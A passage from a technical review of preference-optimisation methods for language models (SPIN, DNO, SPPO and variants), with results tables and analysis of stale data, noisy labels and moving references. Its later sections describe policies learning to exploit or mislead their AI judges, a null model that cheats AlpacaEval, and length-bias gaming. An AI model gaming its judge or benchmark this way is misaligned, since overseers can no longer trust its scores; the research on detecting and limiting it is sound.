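|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O (stored answers, preference model) | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, after three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With the original labels, DP3O closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. The other half presumably comes from generating fresh answers and selecting the best and worst among them. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO and 0.92 for offline DPO.

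A preference model helps even though it learns from the same pairs, because it is less able to memorise noise. When Zhang and colleagues reversed labels at random, a policy trained as a judge could memorise all the reversed labels, but a preference model built on the same network could not. The preference model computes a single score from the network's internal representation of an answer. The policy's judgement depends on the probability of every word, which gives it many more ways to fit a noisy label.

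A better labeller explains some of the advantage of online training, but timing matters as well. In the DeepMind study, the runs on shuffled pairs used the online run's answers and the proxy's labels, but with IPO they did worse than the online run on most tasks.

In the last column, where 45% of labels were reversed, iterative DPO beat the starting model's answers only 17% of the time, and its average score fell with each round. A labeller that guessed at random would push the policy in no particular direction, so a win rate this far below 50% means the preference model had learned to prefer worse answers consistently. Choosing the best and worst of several answers probably made this worse, because it selects pairs on which the labeller's errors are largest. Training on stored answers limited the damage, and offline DPO still beat the starting model slightly more than half the time. Real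 data sets are rarely this noisy, but the result shows that training on fresh answers amplifies whatever the labeller has learned.

### When the fresh answers are poor

Fixed data did better than fresh data in one experiment with an image generator. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that turns written descriptions into images. The fixed data came from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of image pairs in which people had chosen the better image. In the online runs, the model generated eight images per description, and five automatic scorers ranked them to find the best and worst. To save time, the researchers generated these images in only ten steps of refinement, and many were poor.

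They compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the preferred image, with DPO, which contrasts the two images. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original according to three of the five scorers.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on stored images | 73.4% | 80.7% | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuning on fresh images | 40.4% | 46.6% | 53.2% |
| DPO on stored images | 73.3% | 69.8% | 61.7% |
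| DPO on fresh images | 77.4% | 82.5% | 81.0% |

Imitating the stored images worked well because they were better than what the model produced in ten steps. Imitating the best of eight of its own poor images made the model worse on two of the three measures. With DPO, the model's own images worked better than the stored ones, because two poor images can still show which direction is better as long as one is less poor than the other.

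This differs from the Best-of-2 result for text, where imitating fresh winners usually beat imitating stored ones. In that experiment, the stored answers resembled the starting model's own, while the online policy's answers improved as it trained. Imitation depends on the quality of the answers, so it works better with whichever source has better ones, stored or fresh. A contrastive loss depends more on how closely the answers resemble what the model currently produces.

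The DPO comparison confounds freshness with the source of the labels. People labelled the stored pairs, while the five scorers labelled the fresh pairs and then graded every model, which favours online training. Online fine-tuning had the same advantage and still failed, so that result is convincing.

Text models have a milder version of this limit. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* reports that methods using a model's own answers clearly beat offline ones on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but that they were often limited by the quality and diversity of those answers.

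The method in *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) did better than these baselines while generating fewer fresh answers. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), online preference training cannot by itself find good behaviour that the model rarely produces.

### Refresh schedules in recent systems

How stale the answers can be depends partly on the training method, so a refresh schedule that works for one loss may be too slow for another. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) varied the delay between refreshes from 8 to 128 updates on a small Qwen3 model, using rewards from checkable answers instead of preference pairs. At a delay of 128, GRPO reached an average accuracy of 39.0% on five benchmarks, and a standard correction for stale data raised this to 40.7%. The paper's own method, GGPO, stayed between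 46.3% and 46.6% at every delay.

In practice, time and computing limits often determine how often the training pairs are refreshed. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites queries for a large video-search service. Users' interests change, so the developers retrain the model weekly, which limits how long each training cycle can take. In each phase of training, the current model writes a set of candidate queries, a reward function ranks them, and the best and worst form the training pairs. This lets the developers run the scoring at off-peak hours, when it does not compete with live searches. They report that their experience fits the finding that occasional refreshing closes most of the gap to fully online training, but they describe a working system, not a controlled comparison.

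*OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent, a model that answers a question through a long series of searches and other steps, without refreshing the comparisons. Each attempt is expensive, so the developers avoided generating new ones throughout training. Instead, they had their fine-tuned model make several attempts at each task, kept pairs in which one attempt scored strictly higher than the other, and trained with DPO on about 21,000 of them. The pairs are fixed, but they come from the model that DPO starts from, as in the original DPO recipe.

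## SPIN: self-generated losing answers against fixed human ones

Most of the methods so far take both answers in a pair from the same place, either a stored data set or the current model. Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) takes one from each. The winner is always a stored demonstration (an example answer from supervised training) and the latest model writes the loser, so nobody needs to judge the pair. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* to get more out of demonstrations once further supervised training had stopped helping.

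### One iteration

They started from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after supervised training on a collection of dialogues called UltraChat, and took 50,000 prompts and demonstrations from the same collection. In each iteration, the current model π_t writes one answer y' to every prompt. Training then starts from π_t and minimises

average over pairs of −log σ(τ h_t(y, y')),

where y is the demonstration and h_t is the log-ratio gap measured from π_t. This is the DPO loss with π_t as the reference policy. After two passes over the pairs, the trained model replaces π_t, both as the reference and as the opponent that writes the next losing answers.

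One prompt was a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. In the demonstration, the assistant has no current data and names buses as historically the most popular option. The starting model's answer contained exact percentages, such as 55% for cars, which it had probably made up. After one iteration, the model's answer contained no exact percentages.

Over four iterations, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 60.8, 62.1, 63.0 and 63.2. Another pass of supervised training instead lowered the score from 58.1 to 57.2, and DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 reached 61.3. Chen and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human, but OpenAI's models had generated the UltraChat dialogues, so in this test one language model was imitating another.

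### Why training stops at the demonstrations

Let p_data(y) be the probability that a demonstration is y, and take any two answers, a and b. A pair in which a beats b turns up with probability p_data(a)π_t(b), and a pair in which b beats a with probability p_data(b)π_t(a). As in DPO, the loss is lowest when σ(τh_t(a, b)) equals the share of these pairs that a wins, so

τ h_t(a, b) = log[p_data(a)/π_t(a)] − log[p_data(b)/π_t(b)].

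The exact update is therefore

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × [p_data(y)/π_t(y)]^(1/τ).

An answer gains probability if it is more common among the demonstrations than among the model's own answers. Once the two distributions match, the ratio of these frequencies is 1 for every answer and training stops. Supervised training has the same target in theory, so the changing opponent affects the training signal but not which policy is best.

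The exponent 1/τ sets the size of the step. At τ = 1 the model would match the demonstrations after one iteration, and at τ = 5 it would close a fifth of the gap in log-probability. Below τ = 1/2, each update overshoots by more than the error before that update. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the demonstrations contain the first 60% of the time, and the model gives each half the time. At τ = 0.1, the exact update raises the first answer's probability to 98%, and the next update cuts it to about 1 in 120 trillion. This swing comes only from overshooting a fixed target, unlike the circling that cyclic preferences cause.

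Chen and colleagues used τ = 0.1 in their first three iterations without any such collapse, because real training stops far short of the minimum. The loss on a finite data set usually has no finite minimum anyway, as with DPO on one label per pair.

### Authorship as the label

SPIN's update does not account for the quality of an answer. Suppose half the demonstrations for some kind of question contain an error that the model makes only 20% of the time. The erroneous answer then scores log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, and the correct one scores log(0.5/0.8), or −0.47, so SPIN would train the model to make the error more often.

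A judge could reverse the label when the model's answer is better, but SPIN has no judge. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fixed demonstrations limit how well the model can perform. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that pairs with the better answer marked as the loser can destabilise training. They describe SPIN as a game between a policy that imitates the demonstrations and a reward trained to distinguish the policy's answers from them. SPIN's reward has no upper limit, so it can grow very large while fitting misleading pairs. Their version penalises the squared reward, which keeps the optimal reward within fixed bounds.

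### The late fall in SPIN's scores

In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran SPIN for five iterations and compared it with their method of the same name. They started from Zephyr and from the base Mistral model without supervised training on UltraChat. The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks, with iterations numbered from 0.

| Method and model | Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
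| SPIN, Mistral | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| SPACE, Mistral | 48.4 | 50.2 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| SPIN, Zephyr | 44.9 | 46.7 | 47.5 | 48.3 | 47.8 | 47.3 |
| SPACE, Zephyr | 44.9 | 47.4 | 48.1 | 48.5 | 48.7 | 49.0 |

SPIN's scores peak at iteration 2 on both models, but fall only slightly afterwards. On Mistral, about three quarters of the drop at iteration 3 comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, where accuracy fell from 40.3% to 34.9%. Accuracy on GSM8K had already fallen from 38.3% to 32.9% before rising to 40.3%.

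*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also reports a peak at iteration 2 on Zephyr. Its SPIN scores at that iteration are identical to those in the SPACE paper on all eight benchmarks the two papers share, so this is not independent confirmation. By iteration 4 the scores differ widely. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, one paper reports 11.8% for SPIN and the other 22.9%. Results from late iterations evidently vary a great deal with the run or its settings.

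Other evidence is mixed. SPIN also declined after its first round in the SPAC experiment described earlier. In *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that SPIN mostly levelled off. Performance never fell in the original SPIN runs, but Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth after two iterations and raised τ from 0.1 to 5 for the last iteration. They also trained on both the previous iteration's answers and the new ones, whereas the SPIN runs in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* used only the newest.

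### Does the gap vanish?

The SPACE paper attributes the fall to a shrinking gap between the model's answers and the demonstrations as the model improves. If y' is identical to y, then h_t is zero whatever the model's weights are. The loss is then constant, so every policy minimizes it and the model can drift during training. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* relies on the same argument.

The argument is correct for a pair of identical answers, but such a pair simply adds nothing to the update. When two answers partly overlap, *DRIFT* (Liao, Song and Lu) masks the text they share so that training concentrates on the differences. The argument does not carry over to matching distributions. If a model matched the distribution of the demonstrations perfectly, its answers to most prompts would still differ from the demonstrated ones, just as two people with the same writing habits would still write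 different answers.

In that case, y and y' are independent draws from one distribution, so a log-ratio gap of z is as likely as a gap of −z. The average loss over the two is

½[−log σ(τz) − log σ(−τz)].

This is 0.69 when τz is 0 and 0.81 when τz is 1, and it keeps rising as the gap grows. The loss is therefore lowest when every gap is zero, which is true only of the current model. The same result holds for any strictly convex loss, and for the version of IPO that the SPACE paper tests as another method affected by the vanishing gap.

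The vanishing-gap argument holds for a linear loss. It also holds for the formula that the SPACE paper (Wang et al.) gives for SPIN, which subtracts a loss for y' from a loss for y. When the two distributions match, the average losses cancel for every policy. But SPIN's loss applies a nonlinear function to the gap within each pair, so the averages don't cancel.

A weaker claim still holds, which is that late iterations could consist mostly of noise if the number of pairs and the learning rate stay fixed. The signal shrinks as the model approaches its target, but the randomness in the sampled answers does not. In the two-answer example, half the pairs contain two different answers, and the first answer wins 60% of those. About 200 pairs are enough for that lead to reach two standard errors. If the demonstrations contained the first answer only 51% of the time, reaching two standard errors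 would take about 20,000 pairs.

### Scoring each answer separately

SPACE treats the task as classification and scores each answer on its own. Let s(y) = log[π(y)/π_t(y)]. With equal numbers of demonstrations and generated answers, the loss is

average of −log σ(s(y)) − log σ(−s(y')).

The best classifier's odds that an answer is a demonstration are p_data(y)/π_t(y). The exact solution is therefore π = p_data, which contains no τ and does not overshoot. SPACE stops at the same point as SPIN.

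It also has the same weak signal near that point. At the start of an iteration every s is zero, and both methods raise the log-probability of y and lower that of y' with equal weight. The two updates differ only by the factor τ, so noise alone cannot easily explain why one method falls and the other does not.

SPIN and SPACE diverge later in the iteration. Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of a demonstration by 2 and that of the generated answer by 5. SPIN's weights depend only on the gap of 3, so it still gives both answers the same weight. SPACE gives the demonstration a weight of 0.88, which pushes its probability back up, and the generated answer a weight of less than 0.01. SPACE therefore counteracts likelihood displacement, the fall in both answers' probabilities that often occurs in DPO.

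Wang and colleagues measured this fall in SPIN's first iteration, when the demonstrations became less likely and the gap grew only because the likelihood of the generated answers fell faster. Under SPACE, the demonstrations became more likely in the first iteration and then stayed near their new level. SPIN updates its reference policy each iteration, so nothing in the next iteration reverses an earlier fall. Displacement is a plausible cause of the late decline, though SPIN's scores were still rising when the measured fall in likelihood began.

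On Mistral, SPACE raised GSM8K accuracy from 37.7% to 46.0% and IFEval from 23.6% to 35.9%. Its lead over SPIN's best average was about 3 points on Mistral and less than 1 on Zephyr. One reason for the difference may be that raising the probability of demonstrations resembles supervised training, which Zephyr had already received but the base Mistral model had not.

### Keeping old opponents

T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, adds a third answer y₀ from the initial model. After the first iteration, its loss is

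average of −log σ(log π(y) − log π(y')) − 0.1 × log σ(log π(y') − log π(y₀)).

T-SPIN adds a term that favours the latest model's answers over the initial model's, so the model still gets a training signal when its latest answers are hard to tell from the demonstrations. It also replaces the KL penalty towards the previous model with an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many answers. This change removes the reference policy from the loss.

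The table shows averages on Zephyr over a different set of ten benchmarks from those in the SPACE paper. The starting score was 38.6.

| Method | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| T-SPIN without the old answers | 39.8 | 39.5 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 41.8 |
| T-SPIN | 39.8 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 43.5 |

The old answers raised the score, but the version without them also avoided the late decline. Dropping the reference policy may have done more than the old answers to prevent that decline, although scores on individual benchmarks still fluctuated without them.

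Wang and colleagues justify dropping the reference by pointing out that, in nearly half of SPIN's training pairs, the demonstration had the higher reward but the lower probability. But the demonstration would be the less probable answer in half of all pairs even if the model matched the demonstrations perfectly. Dropping the reference also changes where training stops. When the model's distribution matches that of the demonstrations, T-SPIN's main term is lowest if every answer has the same probability, so an exact update would move the model away from the demonstrations. Limited training presumably prevents this in practice.

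Another fix, which the SPACE paper credits to Alami and colleagues, draws the losing answers from a geometric mixture of past models. TPAW, by Li, Zhou and colleagues, keeps a pool of the last three models, each of which supplies losing answers and serves as a reference policy. It gives more weight to the reference against which the new model separates the demonstration from the losing answer least well. It also multiplies a demonstration's score by 6 when the new model assigns the demonstration a lower probability than the reference does.

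On a harder set of six benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 17.7 after supervised training. SPIN raised the score to 19.7 in one iteration but no higher after that, while TPAW reached 20.8 after four. When the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K's own problems, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 54.6% with SPIN and to 56.9% with TPAW. In their GSM8K ablations, removing the pool lowered accuracy the most.

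Keeping answers from earlier versions of the model as losing answers can make training more stable. Once the model stops giving an answer, that answer no longer appears in new samples, so the latest pairs don't prevent it from returning. Stored answers from earlier versions keep it in the training loss. They are also easier to distinguish from demonstrations, which gives a stronger signal.

A pool of past models can also reduce overshooting, but only if the reference policy changes too. When the latest model is both opponent and reference, small errors shrink to zero under the exact update if τ is above 1/2. If a geometric mixture of the last three models supplies only the losing answers, τ must be above 2/3, because training keeps responding to errors that the model has already corrected. If the same mixture is also the reference, τ only has to be above 1/4. TPAW is close to this last arrangement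 because it uses past models in both roles.

Keeping an opponent permanently would shift the model's target away from the demonstrations. Suppose that in the two-answer example a third of the losing answers always came from the initial model, which gives each answer half the time. SPIN's update would then stop only when the pooled answers matched the demonstrations, so the current model would have to give the first answer 65% of the time instead of 60%. A rolling pool avoids this because old models eventually leave it. Li and colleagues found that keeping more than three models slightly lowered performance, which they attribute to the weaker answers of early models.

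## Direct Nash Optimization: self-play scored by an AI judge

SPIN trains the model to prefer the demonstration even when the model's own answer is better. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) also learns from a stronger model's answers, but a judge decides which answer in each pair wins. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues introduced DNO in *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) as a practical way to approach the Nash equilibrium. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues published an independent re-implementation in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (November 2026), based on experiments they had run in 2024.

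### One round of training

The stronger model is the teacher, which was GPT-4o in the main runs of the re-implementation. Each of the three rounds uses a different third of the prompts.

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The teacher adds one answer.
3. The judge, also GPT-4o, sees all six answers together and scores each from 0 to 6. The rubric awards points for relevance, completeness and correctness, and the last point for an expert answer with no unnecessary words.
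4. Any answer that scores at least 5 can be a winner. It forms a pair with every answer that scored at least two points lower. A one-point lead is enough when the model's answer beats the teacher's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly.
5. Up to 30% of the previous round's pairs join the new ones, along with up to 15% of the pairs from the round before that. These old pairs are meant to stop the model from returning to earlier mistakes.
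6. The model makes one pass over all the pairs with the DPO loss, at τ = 0.1. The reference policy is the model as it stood at the start of the round.

Suppose the model's five answers score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 3, and the teacher's answer scores 5. These rules produce eight pairs. Five contain only the model's own answers. In the other three, the teacher's answer wins twice and loses once, to the answer that scored 6. SPIN's rule would have made the teacher's answer beat all five of the model's answers.

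### Where the practical version departs from the theory

Rosset and colleagues analyse a version of DNO in which each round makes the plain self-play update with a step size of 1/τ. This update spirals outwards in the three-answer game. Its guarantee covers only the average of all the models, whereas practical DNO keeps a single model.

Rosset and colleagues also prove that each exact update produces a model that beats the previous one. The new policy maximises p(π ≻ π_t) − τ KL(π, π_t). Staying at π_t would give 1/2, so the new policy must win at least 1/2 + τ KL(π_{t+1}, π_t) of comparisons. However, a series of models can each beat the one before and still return to the first. In the three-answer game, a model that always answers B loses to one that always answers A, which loses to one that always answers C, which loses to the original model, each time by at least 80% to 20%.

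The theoretical loss compares the prediction σ(τh_t(y, y')) with the target σ(p(y ≻ π_t) − p(y' ≻ π_t)). Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so this target never exceeds σ(1), or 0.73, while the DPO loss assumes a target of 1. Rosset and colleagues multiply the win rates and τ by the same constant c, which pushes the targets towards 1 without changing the best policy. For a pair whose win rates differ by 0.5, a target of 0.99 requires c to be about 9. A coefficient of 0.1 in the DPO loss then corresponds to a true τ of 0.011, and the exact update would multiply the winner's odds over the loser by e⁴⁶. Practical DNO avoids this only because training stops long before the loss reaches its minimum.

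Keeping only pairs with a large margin is meant to let the approximation work with a smaller c. We don't know what difference in win rate a two-point rubric margin corresponds to. The choice of minimum margin also seems to matter little. When Tsai and colleagues raised it from one point to five, the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, but the win rate varied by only 2.4 percentage points.

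The opponent also differs between theory and practice. In the theory, the training pairs can include the teacher's answers, but every answer is still scored against the current model, so the teacher affects the data and not the target. In practice, the judge scores the teacher's answer alongside the model's, and the two are often paired. The model therefore trains partly against itself and partly against a fixed, stronger opponent.

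### SPPO, the regression variant

SPPO, from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, starts from the same update but fits each answer separately. It minimises

average over y of (log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η[p(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2])²,

where η is the step size. An answer that ties with the current model should keep its probability, and one that wins should gain. Unlike DPO, the loss cannot reach its minimum by making both answers in a pair less likely.

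SPPO trains without answers from a stronger model. The current model writes five answers to each prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares them to select the best and worst for training. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, three rounds of training raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 17.1% to 28.5%. Iterative DPO with the same judge ended at 22.3%.

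The theory again describes the experiment poorly. Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000, at which an answer with a 60% win rate should become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely. If even 1% of answers had that win rate, their new probabilities would add up to far more than one. No model can meet such targets, so the loss does little more than set the direction of training.

### The replication

Tsai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used AlpacaEval 2 to compare its answers with those of GPT-4o and GPT-4-0613, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4o judged both sets of comparisons. The length-controlled figures use a regression to remove the estimated effect of answer length.

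| Model | Length-controlled, against GPT-4o | Length-controlled, against GPT-4-0613 | Raw, against GPT-4-0613 | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% | 49.6% | 62.2% | 2,237 |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 2,173 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 61.4% | 68.5% | 3,281 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 64.9% | 71.4% | 3,626 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 70.2% | 74.6% | 3,786 |
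| SPPO | 31.3% | 45.9% | 59.4% | 2,241 |
| Online DPO | 29.9% | 42.2% | 58.1% | 2,076 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.4% | 55.2% | 67.6% | 1,873 |

DNO improved in every round and finished ahead of a model nearly nine times its size. But offline DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-0613 than DNO did after either of its first two rounds. Without the length correction, offline DPO lost this lead and did worse than the starting model.

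Models trained with SPPO and online DPO scored below the starting model, but Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusions about either method because they tuned only the learning rate, and tried only two values. Their caution is justified, since the choice of learning rate moved win rates by 5 to 10 points across their experiments, and Wu and colleagues had used SPPO to raise a similar Llama model's win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%. Tsai and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so differences of a few points may be chance.

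An experiment in the original paper bears on why the rounds help. Rosset and colleagues trained Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds, raising its raw win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 7.0% to 25.0%. When they pooled the pairs from all three rounds, shuffled them and retrained from the starting model, the win rate was 18.3%, almost identical to the 18.2% from offline DPO on stored pairs. This resembles DeepMind's finding that an online run's pairs are much less useful when used out of order, although here the pooled run also lost the benefit of a moving reference policy.

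### How much of the gain is distillation?

DNO's gains could come from self-play or from distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger one. Tsai and colleagues removed parts of the procedure in a separate set of runs on the same Llama model. The table gives win rates against GPT-4o.

| Version | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNO | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
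| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher's answer won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Each change lowered the length-controlled score by 6 to 9 points. The run that dropped old pairs started from a model with extra supervised training, and it scored 10 points lower than a run from the same checkpoint that kept them.

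Full DNO gained 12.2 points in length-controlled win rate over the starting model, and the version without teacher answers gained 5.3, so the teacher's answers account for 57% of the improvement by that measure. The gains in raw win rate are 6.3 and 5.4 points, which makes the teacher's share 14%. The two estimates differ so widely because the length correction raised the full run's win rate, even though its answers were the longest in the table. Tsai and colleagues note that they did not validate the correction for answers this long.

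Even the lower estimate leaves out part of what the model learns from GPT-4o. GPT-4o still scored every answer when training used no teacher answers, so the model was learning which answers GPT-4o scores highly.

In another test, the model wrote one answer per prompt instead of five, so no pair could contain two of its own answers, and the number of pairs fell from 68,524 to 6,733. Compared with the five-answer run, the length-controlled win rate rose slightly, from 43.9% to 44.9%, and the raw win rate fell by about two points. Comparisons between the model's own answers, the part of the procedure that most resembles self-play, therefore added little that these tests could detect. The model still wrote fresh answers in each round, so the result fits distillation through fresh data better than it fits an advantage from the game.

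After two rounds, the judge scored the Llama model's answers 0.26 points higher than GPT-4o's on average. This is weak evidence that the student overtook its teacher, because on AlpacaEval the final model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o and lost 416, which is indistinguishable from a tie. A direct test of distillation would be to train the same model on GPT-4o's answers, using supervised training and an equal training budget. Tsai and colleagues did not run this test, though they cite work by Sharma and others in which supervised training on GPT-4's answers beat the AI-feedback methods under study.

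### A stored comparison answer or a sampled one

In the run with one answer per prompt, a judge in effect compares each fresh answer with a stored one. Some recent systems instead compare fresh answers with each other. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a group of answers, and a judge compares one chosen at random with each of the others. For each pair, the judge identifies how the two answers differ, writes criteria based on those differences, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2.

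Choosing one comparison answer at random saves computation. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers takes 120 judgements, while comparing the other 15 with the chosen one takes only 15. Because the comparison answer comes from the current model, an answer's average chance of winning over many draws is its win rate against that model, as in self-play. A stored comparison answer would instead give the win rate against a fixed opponent.

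In the three-answer cycle, the answer that looks best depends on which one is drawn as the opponent, so individual updates can point in conflicting directions even though their average is right. A stored answer gives a steadier signal, but it becomes uninformative once the model beats it nearly every time.

Jia and colleagues report gains from replacing a reward model with their pairwise judge. That experiment changes both the judge and the form of the reward, so it does not show which kind of comparison answer works better. The closest evidence is the one-answer run above and the summarisation test of Nash-MD, and their results conflict. The stored opponent in the Nash-MD test was the weak starting model, whereas GPT-4o's answers were hard to beat throughout. A strong stored answer may keep the training signal useful for longer.

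### Longer answers and a judge with four jobs

The other model in the replication, Mistral 7B Instruct, raised its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 6.8% to 18.4%. Over the same three rounds, its average answer grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters, even though the judge's rubric explicitly rewards succinct answers. Answers also grew with Mistral Large as the judge, reaching 8,264 characters after a single round, so the problem was not unique to GPT-4o's judging.

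Rosset and colleagues saw a similar jump in average answer length in the original experiments, from 162 words to 671 after one round, before it fell to 361. They regard the jump as computation wasted on a spurious signal. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since length-controlled scores also rose. Tsai and colleagues conclude that longer answers would be expected if the model were exploiting the judge, but do not prove that it is.

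The SPPO experiments offer a clearer case because two judges ranked the same models differently. PairRM, which had supplied the training signal, rated the third-round iterative IPO model above the SPPO model from the same round. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, the IPO model scored 20.1% and the SPPO model scored 28.5%. The IPO model's answers were also about a quarter longer, and Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO had exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers.

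The replication's main runs had no second judge that could expose such a disagreement. GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, scored the training answers, judged the benchmark and was one of the two opponents. *Preference Leakage* (2025) shows that judges favour models trained on data from a related model. The paper counts the judge and the data generator as related if they are the same model, if one inherited from the other, or if they belong to the same family. Tsai and colleagues cite average leakage scores of about 24% for the same model and 3–9% for the same family. These figures come from other experiments, so one can't simply subtract them from DNO's gains.

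When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the training judge, the Llama student gained 8.4 length-controlled points instead of 13.6. This is only a partial check, because GPT-4o may have rated answers more accurately, or the student may have learned a style that GPT-4o later scored highly on the benchmark. The researchers also did not record which model wrote the teacher answers in the Llama-judged run.

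*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) shows that a useless model can get a high benchmark score. Its "null model" answers every prompt with the same text, written to mislead the judge, and achieved an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Nothing suggests that the DNO models learned to mislead the judge in this way. But their highest length-controlled score, 70.2% against GPT-4-0613, reflects what GPT-4o prefers and is only indirect evidence of how good the answers are.

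### Errors in stored labels and in a live judge

A fixed data set can contain the same errors that a judge makes, especially if the judge labelled it. Training on the fixed data set and training with the judge can amplify those errors to different degrees.

Suppose one answer in a thousand has a flaw that the judge mistakes for excellence. The judge prefers flawed answers to all normal ones and scores every other comparison as a tie. A flawed answer's win rate against any opponent is then 50 percentage points higher than a normal answer's. At τ = 0.1, an exact update multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by e⁵, or about 148. Offline IPO does this once, which raises the share of flawed answers from 0.1% to 13%. Online IPO with a fixed reference policy stops at the same 13%. DNO updates its reference policy every round, so the multiplication repeats, and after two rounds 96% of answers have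 the flaw.

In this example, the moving reference causes the damage, not self-play. Fresh answers create a separate problem because they can trigger errors by the judge that no stored answer would have. If a flaw is too rare to appear in a stored set, the labels don't reward it. But a live judge can reward slightly flawed answers in one round, which makes more seriously flawed ones likely enough to appear in the next.

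Errors in a fixed preference dataset are also easier to repair, because people can correct them before training begins. In DNO, each round builds on the previous round's answers. Rosset and colleagues warn that annotation errors therefore carry forward and can only be fixed by returning to the round that introduced them.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this process under controlled conditions, using gpt-oss-120b, a strong open model, as the standard of quality. gpt-oss-120b labelled stored answers, smaller Qwen3 models learned to judge from those labels, and new policies were trained against the small judges with reinforcement learning. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, their scores for the policies kept rising while those from gpt-oss-120b began to fall, which is the usual pattern of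 over-optimisation.

When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the scores given by gpt-oss-120b also rose. The researchers read the answers and found that the policies had learned to mislead it. The policies also misled GPT-4.1, the default judge for the newer version of Arena-Hard. On the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

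The judges' accuracy on stored answers was a poor guide to the policies they would produce. After training, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed much less in their agreement with gpt-oss-120b than in the policies they produced. A test on stored answers measures a judge's average error, but training pushes the policy toward the answers that the judge gets most wrong.

### How well the defences work

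Length control corrects one known bias in the evaluation score but doesn't change the training signal, so the model still learns to write long responses. The null model's score also shows that an attack can succeed despite the correction.

*RSPO* adds a penalty to SPPO's loss for moving away from the original reference policy. Because SPPO, like DNO, resets its reference every round, this penalty addresses the repeated multiplication in the example above. The paper tests several penalties, including reverse KL, which is the usual KL penalty, and forward KL. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's answers instead of the trained model's, so it penalises the model when answers the reference would have given become unlikely.

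On Mistral 7B, a combination of the two raised the third-round length-controlled win rate from 28.5% to 35.4%. Extra training did not close the gap for a replicated SPPO run, which reached only 29.2% in the best of its nine rounds. The combination also made answers to the same prompt more varied. The win rate rose from 38.8% to 43.7% on Llama 3 8B and from 50.5% to 51.8% on Gemma 2B.

A stronger forward KL penalty shortened answers but lowered the raw win rate. A stronger reverse KL penalty raised the win rate but made answers longer, even though the original model wrote shorter ones. These penalties clearly help on the benchmark, but we cannot conclude from the higher scores alone that the model exploits its judge less. Liu and colleagues found no improvement from a KL penalty in their experiments and left it out by default.

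Using a separate judge for evaluation is a more direct safeguard. *SocialCoach* (2026), a system that plans practice exercises for social skills, uses one judge to compare pairs of plans, in random order, during training and an independent judge to score single plans in the final evaluation. Experts who do not know which system produced a plan rate a subset of the plans.

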